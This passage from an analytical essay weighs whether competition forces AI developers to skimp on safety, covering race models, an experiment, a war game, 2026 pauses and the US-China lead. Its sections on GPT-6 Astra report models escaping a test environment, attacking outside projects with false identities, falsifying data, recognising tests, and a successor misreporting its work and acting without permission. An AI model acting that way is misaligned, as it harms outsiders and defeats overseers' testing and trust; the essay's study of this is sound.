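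The lab would finish about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize would fall from one in three to about one in 80. Its expected value in the model would be about a fifth lower, even after accounting for the smaller chance of catastrophe.

A more moderate policy looks much better. If the lab cut its research from 50 to 10 percent, it would finish about ten months after its rivals and still have nearly a one in five chance of winning the prize. The risk of catastrophe would fall to 68 percent, and the lab's expected value would be only about 2 percent lower. A lab that has chosen its most profitable speed loses little by going somewhat slower, because the extra speed was barely worth the added danger even to the lab. This seriously weakens the claim that competition leaves a developer no room for caution.

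How much one lab's restraint reduces risk depends on how each lab contributes to the total hazard. In Gan's model, each lab brings its own hazard, so a careful lab lowers the total even if it is behind. This assumption suits loss of control. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the hazard depends only on the more capable firm, so a follower that slows down does not directly reduce it. That assumption suits misuse of the best available AI system.

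Rivals may respond to restraint by speeding up. Gan finds that the response to a small slowdown depends on the size of the prize relative to the business each lab keeps anyway. With two labs, the rival always slows down a little. With three, the others slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times as much as that business, and with four, only if it is worth more than eight times as much. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. In his three-lab example, the prize is worth exactly three times as much, so a small slowdown does not change the others' speed.

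Bueno de Mesquita is more optimistic about a lab that slows down. According to UChicago News, he and his co-authors conclude that if one firm convincingly commits to more safety and slower development, its competitors should slow down as well.

### More competitors

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts a larger share into speed, and the risk rises. Above a critical number of firms, the firms in the model keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

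The same cutoff determines how extra resources affect safety. Giving every firm more money or computing power always brings AGI sooner, but when there are few firms it can also make the result safer, because they can do more safety work while still racing. Limiting computing power could therefore reduce safety in a concentrated industry. The paper suggests that governments might limit the number of competitors and support those that remain.

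In Gan's scenario, two labs take 28 months and face a 53 percent chance of catastrophe. Four or five labs put everything they can into research, finish in under 15 months and face an 81 percent chance. Gan assumes here that the number of labs doesn't change the industry's total danger at any given speed. If each additional lab adds its own danger, individual labs may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case he calculated.

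The advantage a head start gives matters as much as the number of labs. If a head start counts for half as much as in Gan's main scenario, the three labs take 29 months, with a 49 percent chance of catastrophe. If it counts for twice as much, they race as fast as possible. Emery-Xu and colleagues likewise found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead has a large effect on the chance of winning. A developer that exaggerates the importance of being first may therefore persuade its rivals to race harder.

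Requiring more safety work without limiting speed leaves much of the risk in place. When Gan requires every racing lab in his model to devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety, the labs raise research to 75 percent and leave nothing for customers. The risk falls from 75 to 54 percent, whereas the same safety effort under a common rule would bring it to 4 percent. For this reason, he expects that the White House Accord, which audits safety but does not limit speed, will not slow the race. The extra safety work is still worth having, because it reduces the risk by slightly more than one lab's extreme restraint did.

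Gan argues that publishing everything would slow the race. If every lab shared its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear all the danger that its research added. The labs would then settle at the same pace as under a common rule. In practice, labs publish late and withhold some findings. Published findings would also reach foreign rivals, which his model leaves out.

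### How far competition forces a developer's hand

The models support the core of the competitive-disadvantage argument. Rational developers can cut back on safety even though all of them would prefer a more careful race, and one developer's restraint usually achieves much less than a rule that applies to all of them.

But the argument's premises, that the danger is grave and that rivals will go on regardless, are harder to combine than its users may assume. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a low hazard supports the second premise, because both firms then prefer to race. Neither races reluctantly, so any complaint about the race has to come from outsiders who would share the disaster. If the hazard is high enough that the firms wish everyone would slow down, it is also high enough to sustain a pacing arrangement between them, provided they can detect cheating soon enough. An executive who says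 that the danger is grave and the race is unstoppable therefore needs to explain what prevents such an arrangement. The reason could be secrecy, a large number of rivals, or a rival that thinks the danger is small.

Fudenberg and Koh's model assumes that firms know the hazard, which real developers have to guess. In the worked example, two firms that believe the hazard is 2 percent a year will race, and each will correctly predict that the other will too. If the true figure is 8 percent, both would have been better off pacing, but neither could discover the mistake from the other's behaviour. Even good information may not be enough to prevent such a race if people react to being behind more strongly than these models assume. Researchers can test for this by putting people in a race in an experiment.

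## How people and companies behave when behind, and what caution has cost them

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired strangers over the internet and asked each to act as a company racing another for technological supremacy. In every round, both players chose between a Safe move, which took them one step forward, and an Unsafe move, which took them one and a half. An Unsafe move immediately paid 2.4 or 2 units, depending on what the rival did, while a Safe move paid 1 or 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each.

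A player who won or tied could still suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of that player's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Someone in the 60 percent group who chose Unsafe half the time faced a 30 percent risk. Players could see each other's moves, earnings, risk and progress.

For a race of nine rounds, the expected length, the rules imply these average earnings:

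| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players always choose Safe | 59 each | 59 each | 59 each |
| One player chooses Unsafe once, the other never does | 109 for the first, 9 for the other | 103 and 9 | 99 and 9 |
| Both always choose Unsafe | 61 each | 27 each | 7 each |

A player needs only one Unsafe move to beat a rival who makes none, so the temptation is strong even when the maximum risk is 90 percent. If both players choose Unsafe every time, they lose most of their earnings in the two riskier groups but nothing in the group with a 10 percent maximum risk.

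### What the players did

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main predictions, recording them publicly before collecting the data. They expected players to choose Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, and they expected a player's taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe moves. Both predictions failed. The main regressions cover 338 participants and 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards. Players in both groups chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time, so the average player in the 90 percent group who won had roughly an even chance of losing everything.

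The researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing the first results. Its members chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. The difference from the other groups was statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in regressions that adjusted for age, sex, nationality and willingness to take risks. The groups differed in nationality from the start, with 69 percent of the 10 percent group coming from South Africa, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group.

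After both predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players reacted to each other. If a player had just chosen Safe and was in an average position, a rival's Unsafe move raised the odds of an Unsafe reply by 80 to 90 percent. The p-value, the probability of a pattern at least this strong arising by chance if there were no real effect, was 0.001 or 0.002 depending on the specification, below the usual threshold of 0.05.

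The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is much weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step that a player was behind was associated with 34 percent higher odds of choosing Unsafe next (p = 0.048), in a regression that controls for the player's first move. Without that control, the figure falls to 27 percent (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimate is in the opposite direction, and in the regressions that average over all situations, being behind isn't associated with more Unsafe moves. In the type of regression that the researchers had preregistered, neither position (p = 0.064) nor the rival's last move (p = 0.057) quite reaches significance.

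Even a solid result about position would be hard to interpret, because only winners and tied players could suffer a setback. A player who was certain to lose could choose Unsafe without any risk and earn more in each round, which is reason enough to abandon caution even without a fear of falling behind. In reality, a developer in second place can still cause a disaster.

The players also risked only their own earnings, whereas the competitive-disadvantage argument is mostly about dangers that fall on rivals and bystanders too. People might take more care if they could hurt someone else, or less if someone else bore part of the loss, and the experiment didn't test which. Every player had a rival, so the experiment doesn't measure how much competition itself reduced safety.

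To explain the pattern, Fernández Domingos and Han built a model in which people copy strategies that earn more. At a maximum risk of 90 percent, the stable strategy is to start with a Safe move and then repeat whatever the rival did last. At the lower risks, players do better by starting with an Unsafe move. The model matched the results best when the researchers assumed that earnings had very little influence on which strategies players copied, so it describes their behavior only loosely.

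There is still some evidence that one competitor's haste leads others to hurry, which bears on the premise that rivals will go on whatever a company does. Players were less likely to choose Unsafe after a rival chose Safe, and the pacing arrangements in Fudenberg and Koh's model could last only if rivals responded this way. But these are correlations from a short game between anonymous people who couldn't talk to each other and had a couple of pounds at stake.

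### Playing at governments and companies

Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the race to advanced AI, is more detailed and less controlled. Teams play the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu. They negotiate, allocate their research capacity and take secret actions until somebody builds an AI as transformative as the steam engine. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between 2020 and 2024.

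The companies in these games generally raced. They stressed safety when talking to governments but often gave it low priority in their own research. Some teams signed agreements to slow down but secretly carried on, including one playing Microsoft that had promised to do no frontier research until the safety work was complete. Several teams often finished in the same turn. Each then rolled dice to determine whether its system was safe, and a single bad roll meant a bad ending for everyone. The players raced even though they shared the risk, unlike the participants in the experiment.

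The designers wrote the rules so that companies race ahead unless governments act early, and one purpose of the game is to make players aware of catastrophic risks, so the 43 games are not independent tests of how people behave. The findings come from the recollections of the three senior facilitators, which an outside specialist helped them organise. The findings are most informative about things the rules didn't require, such as how often players broke their promises. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also report that good endings almost always needed coordination between competitors, and that players usually achieved it only when a government stepped in.

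### From ChatGPT to GPT-6 Astra

Real companies have also become less cautious under pressure. In January 2023, weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, the New York Times reported that Google was prepared to accept more risk in releasing AI products. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI, which had once given testers months with a new model, now gave some of them days. OpenAI said automated tests had made the work faster. Google was behind in chatbots when it changed its approach, but OpenAI had the most popular one. Falling behind therefore can't explain both cases, and a leader with close rivals seems to feel much the same pressure.

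OpenAI slowed down several times in 2026, first in response to an accident in July, when its models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Miranda (2026), in *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados*, reported in August that after finding safety risks in its next model, Astra, the company had stopped training its most advanced models for two weeks. The pause covered only reinforcement learning on models that OpenAI meant to deploy. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI also suspended any internal work with Astra that didn't meet its new safeguards until the work met them.

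OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. It was the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the company's own framework. At that level, a model with the right tools can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The public version refuses advanced hacking tasks, and OpenAI planned to give vetted security specialists wider access in stages.

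OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) summarises two outside organisations' tests of the model's alignment. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran simulated hacking exercises, which touched no real systems, in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked software projects outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, sometimes inventing false identities to win the developers' trust. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often wrote in its reasoning that the situation might be simulated, and the institute couldn't tell how much this had influenced its actions. In separate tests, the institute found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research without being asked to.

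Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days to test Astra. In one exercise, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But in about half of the samples at the highest reasoning-effort setting, Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it was being tested. Given this and the short time available, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

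According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI went ahead with the launch even though its outside testers had reported being unable to judge the model's safety. That claims more than the system card does. Apollo was judging how much its own results could show, and the institute reached some conclusions, including an unwelcome one about hacking. But it is fair to say that neither organisation gave OpenAI strong evidence that the model would behave well outside a test.

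A delay is much more useful when somebody has a plan for using it. More time would have dealt with one of Apollo's two reasons for doubt, but not the other unless the testers had also found a way to keep Astra from recognising a test.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the launch, defends the release mainly by comparing Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of about 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitors flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra 34 times, against 73 for Sol. The overview also describes new monitoring of the model's actions, though it admits that Astra had become harder to monitor. These reasons for the release don't depend on what a rival was doing. But half as many flags needn't mean half as much harm when the new model can do far more damage with each lapse.

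### The model that OpenAI shelved

Less than a month later, OpenAI called off the October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). According to the Russian-language InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal, the new model was better at writing and at handling long tasks without help. But it misreported what it had done more often than the previous version did, and it sometimes started work without the user's permission or tried to reach outside services when that might be unsafe.

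On its face, this contradicts the claim that competition leaves no room for caution. OpenAI had a more capable model nearly ready, and it announced the decision the day before its annual developers' conference, when a launch would have drawn the most attention. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the company has "an extremely high bar" for what it ships to users.

The sacrifice was smaller than it sounds, though. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra that same month and two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the week before, and a spokesperson said that others would follow soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. Customers lost an upgrade, but OpenAI kept the underlying model and intends to train it further for use in later GPT-6 models. OpenAI did temporarily halt the training of some of its most advanced models, but InfoCity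 reports that this didn't affect GPT-6.1 Astra.

So OpenAI released the model whose test results were hard to interpret and withheld the one that clearly failed. A company can do that in good faith, but it is then more likely to release a model with a danger that tests measure poorly than one with a danger they measure well.

### Did the pauses cost anything?

The second premise holds that safeguards cost position. If short pauses did serious damage, some trace of it might have appeared in 2026.

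| Company and time | What it held back | What is known about its position afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February to June | Release of Mythos | Amodei estimated that it had given up much of a lead of several months |
| OpenAI, August | Two weeks of training for models meant for deployment | GPT-6 Astra led several benchmarks in September |
| OpenAI, September | Training of some of its most advanced models | Any effect would appear in later models |
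| OpenAI, October | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | It had just released three other GPT-6 models |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | Any effect would appear in later models |

*Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*, in the Bulgarian newspaper Стандарт, reports that Astra came first on benchmarks of unfamiliar puzzles, hard mathematics and professional computer work. It also beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on several other tests, though not all. So a company can pause for two weeks and still launch a leading model. Without the pause, though, Astra might have been a little better, or launched earlier and led the rankings for longer.

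Revenue is a more direct measure of what a company loses, but the reported figures are too imprecise to show the effect of a short pause. The press usually reports unaudited run rates, meaning a recent month's sales multiplied by 12. Suppose a company has a run rate of $50 billion that grows by 8 percent a month, and a pause sets its growth back by two weeks. Its run rate is then 3.8 percent, or $1.9 billion, lower than it would have been. That difference would be lost to rounding if an unnamed source told a reporter the run rate was "about $50 billion". Sales would also still be rising, so someone who compared the months before and after the pause might conclude that caution had cost nothing.

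User numbers are likely to be even less sensitive to a training pause, because the existing products stay available throughout.

OpenAI and Anthropic also slowed within months of each other, and if both lose a few weeks, their relative positions barely change. This is useful evidence about what happens when rivals slow at around the same time, but it doesn't show what would happen to a company that stopped while everyone else continued. Companies are probably more willing to pause when they have a strong product on sale, or when an accident has made continuing look worse than stopping, so the pauses they choose are likely to do them less harm than the ones they decide against would have done.

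Amodei's estimate for Mythos is the only one in the table that concerns lost competitive position. He made it while defending his company's record, when a larger sacrifice would have made the company look better. The effect of delaying a release is also a poor guide to how much ground a company would lose by pausing training.

### When customers pay for safety

Caution may also win customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. An agency loses money or reputation with each such accident, so the agencies have a reason to pay for safety training, either by doing it themselves or through the fee they negotiate with the supplier.

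Competition makes the agencies in the model invest more in safety. Suppose two of them sell fairly similar holidays (0.8 on the model's scale from 0 to 1), and each has costs equal to half the highest price anyone would pay. If only one agency has fewer accidents and its costs fall by a tenth, Tsoy's equations imply that its profit rises by 36 percent, before it pays for the safety work, while its rival's falls by 13 percent. If both make the same improvement, each gains only 21 percent. Part of the gain from being safer is profit taken from the competitor, so the agencies generally invest more in safety than would maximise their joint profit.

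The supplier, by contrast, recovers through its fees only part of the benefit that its safety training brings to every agency. Tsoy finds that it may therefore invest too little. For example, if the training would cost the supplier 60, save the agencies 100 and raise the fees by 50, the supplier won't do it. A legal minimum for safety raises investment in the model, but a strict minimum also lowers profits and could slow adoption or drive the supplier out of the market.

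Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, and in the main version of the model, accidents don't damage the supplier's reputation. The model has only one supplier, so the agencies can't punish it by switching to a safer competitor. Safety training costs money but causes no delay and doesn't make the AI less useful. The results therefore can't show whether a frontier developer loses its place by waiting. They do help explain why customers will pay for safety only when an accident would hurt them and they could see what caused it.

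Some of OpenAI's safety work fits this description well. In adversarial tests set in simulated workplaces, Astra produced unwanted outcomes such as unauthorised purchases and leaked data in 3.4 percent of cases, compared with 18.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. (With the default rules on asking users for confirmation, the rates were 3.0 and 8.0 percent.) A business that lets an AI agent use its accounts has good reason to prefer the lower rate. Customers would also have noticed the faults of GPT-6.1 Astra, since few people want an assistant that lies about what it has done. OpenAI had both a commercial and a public-spirited reason to shelve that model, so the decision is weak evidence that it would accept a real loss to protect outsiders.

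Attacks like those in the UK institute's exercises would harm the maintainers and users of other people's software, who aren't parties to the sale. The customer might not even find out about an attack, let alone pay to prevent it.

### The best case that caution costs a company its place

A company may still lose its position by being careful. Even 80,000 Hours, which wants the industry to slow down, accepts that a company can lose customers, investors and researchers with every week it holds back. Each of these losses can lead to others, because revenue pays for the computing power needed for the next model, which attracts more revenue. Gruetzemacher and colleagues observe that talented researchers prefer to work with other talented researchers at the laboratories making the most exciting advances. A company that slips to third place for half a year could therefore lose the people and money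 it needs to recover, even if its customers would happily return.

Permanent safeguards attract less attention than pauses but may well set a company back more. OpenAI now monitors everything that Astra does with tools for outside customers, at what it calls "significant compute cost". If such monitoring took 5 percent of a company's computing power (an invented figure), the company would lose more computing every year than it would by switching everything off for two weeks. A competitor that skipped the monitoring could put the savings into research or lower prices. Refusing hacking requests also loses a company revenue, because some of the customers it turns away are legitimate security firms.

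The record of 2026 may also understate how much caution can hurt a company, since it contains only the precautions that companies were willing to take. If a six-month halt would ruin a developer, no developer will try one, and outsiders will see only short pauses that seem to do no harm.

This is a good argument against inferring from OpenAI's two-week pause that a company could safely stop for half a year. It doesn't count against the pause itself, because the benchmarks of September 2026 make it hard to claim that a company would lose its place among the leaders in two weeks. The competitive-disadvantage argument would be much stronger if someone could point to a company that kept an expensive safeguard for a year while a close rival did without it, and that lost customers to the rival for that reason. The pauses of 2026 provide no such example, and they were too short and too close together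 to rule one out.

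## The United States and China

American officials who reject a safeguard because of China rely on the claims that it would use up much of the US lead in AI and that losing the lead would do grave, perhaps permanent harm. Researchers can roughly measure the lead and estimate how much of it a safeguard would use up. The claim about harm is mostly a forecast about technology that doesn't exist yet, and some of the people making it sell AI systems or have invested in them.

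### How far behind China is

When people say that China is seven months behind, they normally mean that its best model is about as good as the best American model was seven months ago. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls this the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap is the time China will need to reach today's American level. It is more useful for a country considering slowing down, but it requires a forecast, so most published estimates measure the backward-looking gap.

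Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch later compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, and found a gap of six to seven months, according to *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* in Tom's Hardware.

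Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones can vary by several months depending on the test. Håvard Tveit Ihle, of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, put Chinese models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on tests whose questions are secret. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports that he suspects Chinese developers train for the public tests, possibly unintentionally. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, placed the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind and said the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* cautions that CAISI probably has a political agenda and notes that an independent index shows a fairly steady gap.

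The UK's AI Security Institute found the opposite trend: the gap shrank from between six and ten months for most of 2025 to between four and seven months in 2026. The finding covers only cyber tasks, though NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* presents it as a general result. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, as summarised by Caixin Global (2026), put the top American and Chinese models 2.7 percent apart. That is compatible with a gap of seven months, because a small difference in scores can represent months of work when the leading models are all near the maximum score on a test.

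Epoch dates each model from its public release. ChinaTalk points out that American developers often keep their best models in-house for months while Chinese developers tend to rush theirs out, and its author therefore adds about two months to the American lead. A lead of six to nine months fits most of the evidence.

The lead in computing power is much larger, but estimates range from fivefold to fiftyfold because they count different things. The United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours. China narrows that difference by buying, smuggling and renting American chips. The United States has 74 percent of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China has 14 percent, a ratio of about five, according to a Federal Reserve analysis cited by Just Security. Those are national totals, and the AI Futures Project notes that many AI companies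 and other users share the chips in both countries. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, found that leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as leading Chinese developers, even counting what the Chinese developers rent abroad.

### How much China gains by following

In an analysis published in December 2026, ChinaTalk considers what would happen to Chinese AI if American developers slowed down. It first estimates how far behind China would be if it couldn't follow American work. On past trends, 16 times the computing power should produce a lead of about 13 months. The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months, which leaves roughly the seven-month gap that Epoch observes. Adding the 6.5 months back to Epoch's seven gives ChinaTalk's estimate of 13 to 14 months.

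The author compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who meets less wind by riding behind the leader. Besides using distillation, a developer that waits a few months can buy the same training data far more cheaply, adopt methods that others have proved, and pick up ideas from blog posts, parties or spies. The author therefore suspects that following is worth somewhat more than 6.5 months.

But the 6.5-month figure depends heavily on the ratio of 16. If 16 times the computing power is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth 3.25 months. A fivefold advantage would then be worth about 7.5 months, close to the gap that Epoch observes, so copying would explain almost none of China's position.

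The direct evidence on distillation is mixed. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes a study in which a small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent after it learned from 800,000 examples written by DeepSeek's most powerful model. This is good evidence that learning from a strong model helps a weak one, but weaker evidence about models that are already nearly as strong. Anthropic reported that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* examined what three Chinese developers had used Claude for in an earlier case and judged the effect "very mixed". Brookings adds that distillation can't fully explain China's progress, since Chinese laboratories have published innovations of their own.

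A better test began in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI made distillation harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests it has cut the data taken by 90 to 99 percent, and it might give up 5 to 7 percent of its revenue as a result. Zhipu then missed its November date for GLM-5.5, partly because of these defences, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

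The effect of the limits on distillation is hard to isolate because Washington restricted access to overseas computing at the same time. Since 19 November, overseas data centres have needed a licence to rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, reportedly expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests a way to tell the two effects apart in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). He expects limits on distillation to slow updates to existing models first, and limits on computing to delay the large training runs behind new flagships.

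Copying also has limits. Epoch AI notes that even a company that understood a rival's innovations immediately would need perhaps three months for a new training run, while the rival continued to improve. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, reportedly banned his AI laboratory from distilling other companies' models. According to a Chinese press account relayed in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he said that copying Claude could keep narrowing the gap but would hardly take ByteDance past it. China would probably continue developing AI if American developers slowed down, but some of its speed depends on their progress.

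### What slowing down would take from the lead

If American developers stopped entirely, China might catch up in about seven months by learning everything it could from models already released, or in 13 or 14 months if it had to rely on its own work. On either estimate, the United States would still be ahead after a six-week stop, but it might not be after a one-year stop.

ChinaTalk considers two milder policies. One limits what goes into development, such as computing power or the use of AI to automate AI research. The rate of 3.25 months per doubling gives a rough estimate of the effect of cutting computing power, although the effect also depends on how copying works. Copying might move China forward by a fixed 6.5 months, or it might close half of whatever gap exists.

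| Computing power that American developers give up | Lead without copying | Lead if copying is worth 6.5 months | Lead if copying closes half the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| One tenth | 12.5 | 6 | 6.3 |
| Half | 9.8 | 3.3 | 4.9 |
| Three quarters | 6.5 | 0 | 3.3 |

ChinaTalk concludes that limits of this kind would use up a substantial part of the lead but probably not all of it. The arithmetic supports this for cuts of up to half. With a cut of three quarters, the lead survives only if copying becomes less valuable as the gap narrows. The calculation also can't estimate the effect of a ban on automated research, which could reduce the lead far more than giving up chips would if AI comes to do most of that research.

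The other policy lets developers work at full speed but makes them hold finished models for longer. Suppose the extra delay is six months and, in the extreme case, Chinese developers progress only by matching each American model seven months after its release. For the first six months, the public sees no new American models, and the visible gap shrinks from seven months to one. Once the delayed models start to arrive, the visible gap grows back to seven months because Chinese developers have run out of new models to copy. American developers have kept advancing in private, so their true lead has grown from seven months to 13.

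At the other extreme, China learns nothing from American releases. The true lead then stays at seven months, while the visible lead shrinks to one month and remains there. Reality is presumably between these extremes, which supports ChinaTalk's view that delaying releases would preserve the true lead and might widen it.

The policy still has weaknesses. Developers would lose revenue that pays for computing power, even if much of it didn't go to Chinese firms, as ChinaTalk expects. A spy who stole an unreleased model would avoid the delay. And a government would have to keep the policy in place through several months in which China seemed to have caught up.

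### What testing rules would cost

Most proposed safety laws require much less than this. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimates the cost of laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. These laws mainly require large developers to publish safety policies, test for catastrophic abilities and report what they find.

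Alexander estimates the cost of safety testing from the budgets of METR and Apollo Research, which he puts at $5 million and $15 million a year. He allows $25 million for a large company to do the same work. Writing before GPT-6 came out, he guessed that training it would cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so the tests would add at most 0.1 percent. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delay would make the true figure about ten times higher, or 1 percent. He adds another 1 percent for the next round of rules, such as outside audits. If the United States can train a model ten times as large as China's best, a 2 percent rise in costs would reduce that ratio to about 9.8.

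He doesn't convert this into time, but we can do so from his assumptions. He equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years, so a 2 percent rise in costs would shorten the lead by three to six days. If the rules raised costs by 10 percent, the lead would shrink by two to four weeks.

The estimate is weakest on delay, which Alexander includes in a percentage of training costs based on informal conversations. His figure is believable for the laws he describes, but it doesn't apply to a law that delays work on the next model. Such a law could shorten the lead by weeks, however little the tests cost. The training cost is also a guess, and the same tests would burden a developer with a smaller budget more.

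Alexander's comparison with chip exports is harder to dismiss. He cites an Institute for Progress projection that selling advanced chips to China would cut the American advantage in computing power from at least tenfold to about twofold. On his assumptions, that would shorten the American lead by 8 to 17 months. David Sacks said that every month counts, yet as a White House adviser he pushed to loosen restrictions on chip sales abroad. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, defends such sales as a way to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. 80,000 Hours notes that this argument suits Nvidia's business. An official who believes Huang's argument would still have to explain why the country can risk months of its lead on chip sales but not a few days on safety tests.

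Some safety rules may even protect the US lead over China. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report how they secure unreleased models against theft. If that security stops Chinese spies from stealing a model, China has to build its own.

### What coming second would mean

In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects billions of automated scientists to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. In the Gulf War of 1991, a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31. At ten years of progress per year, a country two or three years ahead in superintelligence would have a lead of the same size. Aschenbrenner thinks it could find and destroy an opponent's nuclear weapons before they were used. He also thinks a dictator with such a lead could make his rule permanent,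 because robot police would never join a rebellion.

By the same arithmetic, a lead of six to nine months would be worth about five to eight years of military progress, a serious advantage but much smaller than the coalition's. To conclude that a lead of months would be decisive, Aschenbrenner must also assume that AI systems, once they can do AI research, will go from roughly human ability to far beyond it within months. He calls this plausible, but nobody has been able to test it. The claim that every month counts depends far more on this assumption than on any measurement of Chinese models.

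Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes a less extreme case with more present-day evidence. It describes a continuing contest for advantage rather than a race with a finish line. The Chinese Communist Party already uses AI for censorship and for surveillance in Xinjiang, and better models would make repression cheaper. China's armed forces are buying commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Anthropic also argues that if a Chinese developer had built a model like Mythos first, the party could have used it to penetrate American infrastructure. Being first has shown some value, since Firefox's makers used Mythos to fix more security bugs in one month than they fixed in all of 2025.

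Anthropic also argues that a close race makes everyone less careful, and that China might be even less careful if it led. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. In CAISI's tests, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for American models. These findings come from outside Anthropic, but the company selected them to support policies that would also hold back its Chinese competitors. They are better evidence of how Chinese models behave today than of what would happen if China led.

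In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the prospect of a decisive advantage is a reason not to race. If superintelligence would let one country dominate all the others, its rivals have a strong reason to attack the project before it succeeds. A system that could defeat a great power would also be very hard for its makers to control. Whoever did control it might no longer need to obey voters or courts, so winning the race could end a country's democracy. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States and China face a trust dilemma, in which each would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same.

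Aschenbrenner accepts much of the danger but draws a different conclusion. He thinks a treaty would collapse because either side could abandon it and race for superintelligence, so the safest course is for democracies to build a long lead and use part of it to work on safety. The disagreement is largely about whether each country could check that the other was complying. *The Manhattan Trap* makes the third and fourth premises hard to hold together, because someone who says that the winner will dominate the world can't also treat the risks of war and lost control as modest. It doesn't show that coming second is harmless, since a rival might win the race without a war or an accident.

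People who doubt that the AI race will have a single winner often cite the market. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, for example, reports that the most popular model among users of Cursor, a programming tool, changed almost every month in 2025. This suggests that commercial leads don't last and that losing one for a few months is bearable, but it provides little evidence about whether a military lead would last.

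### How large a lead is enough

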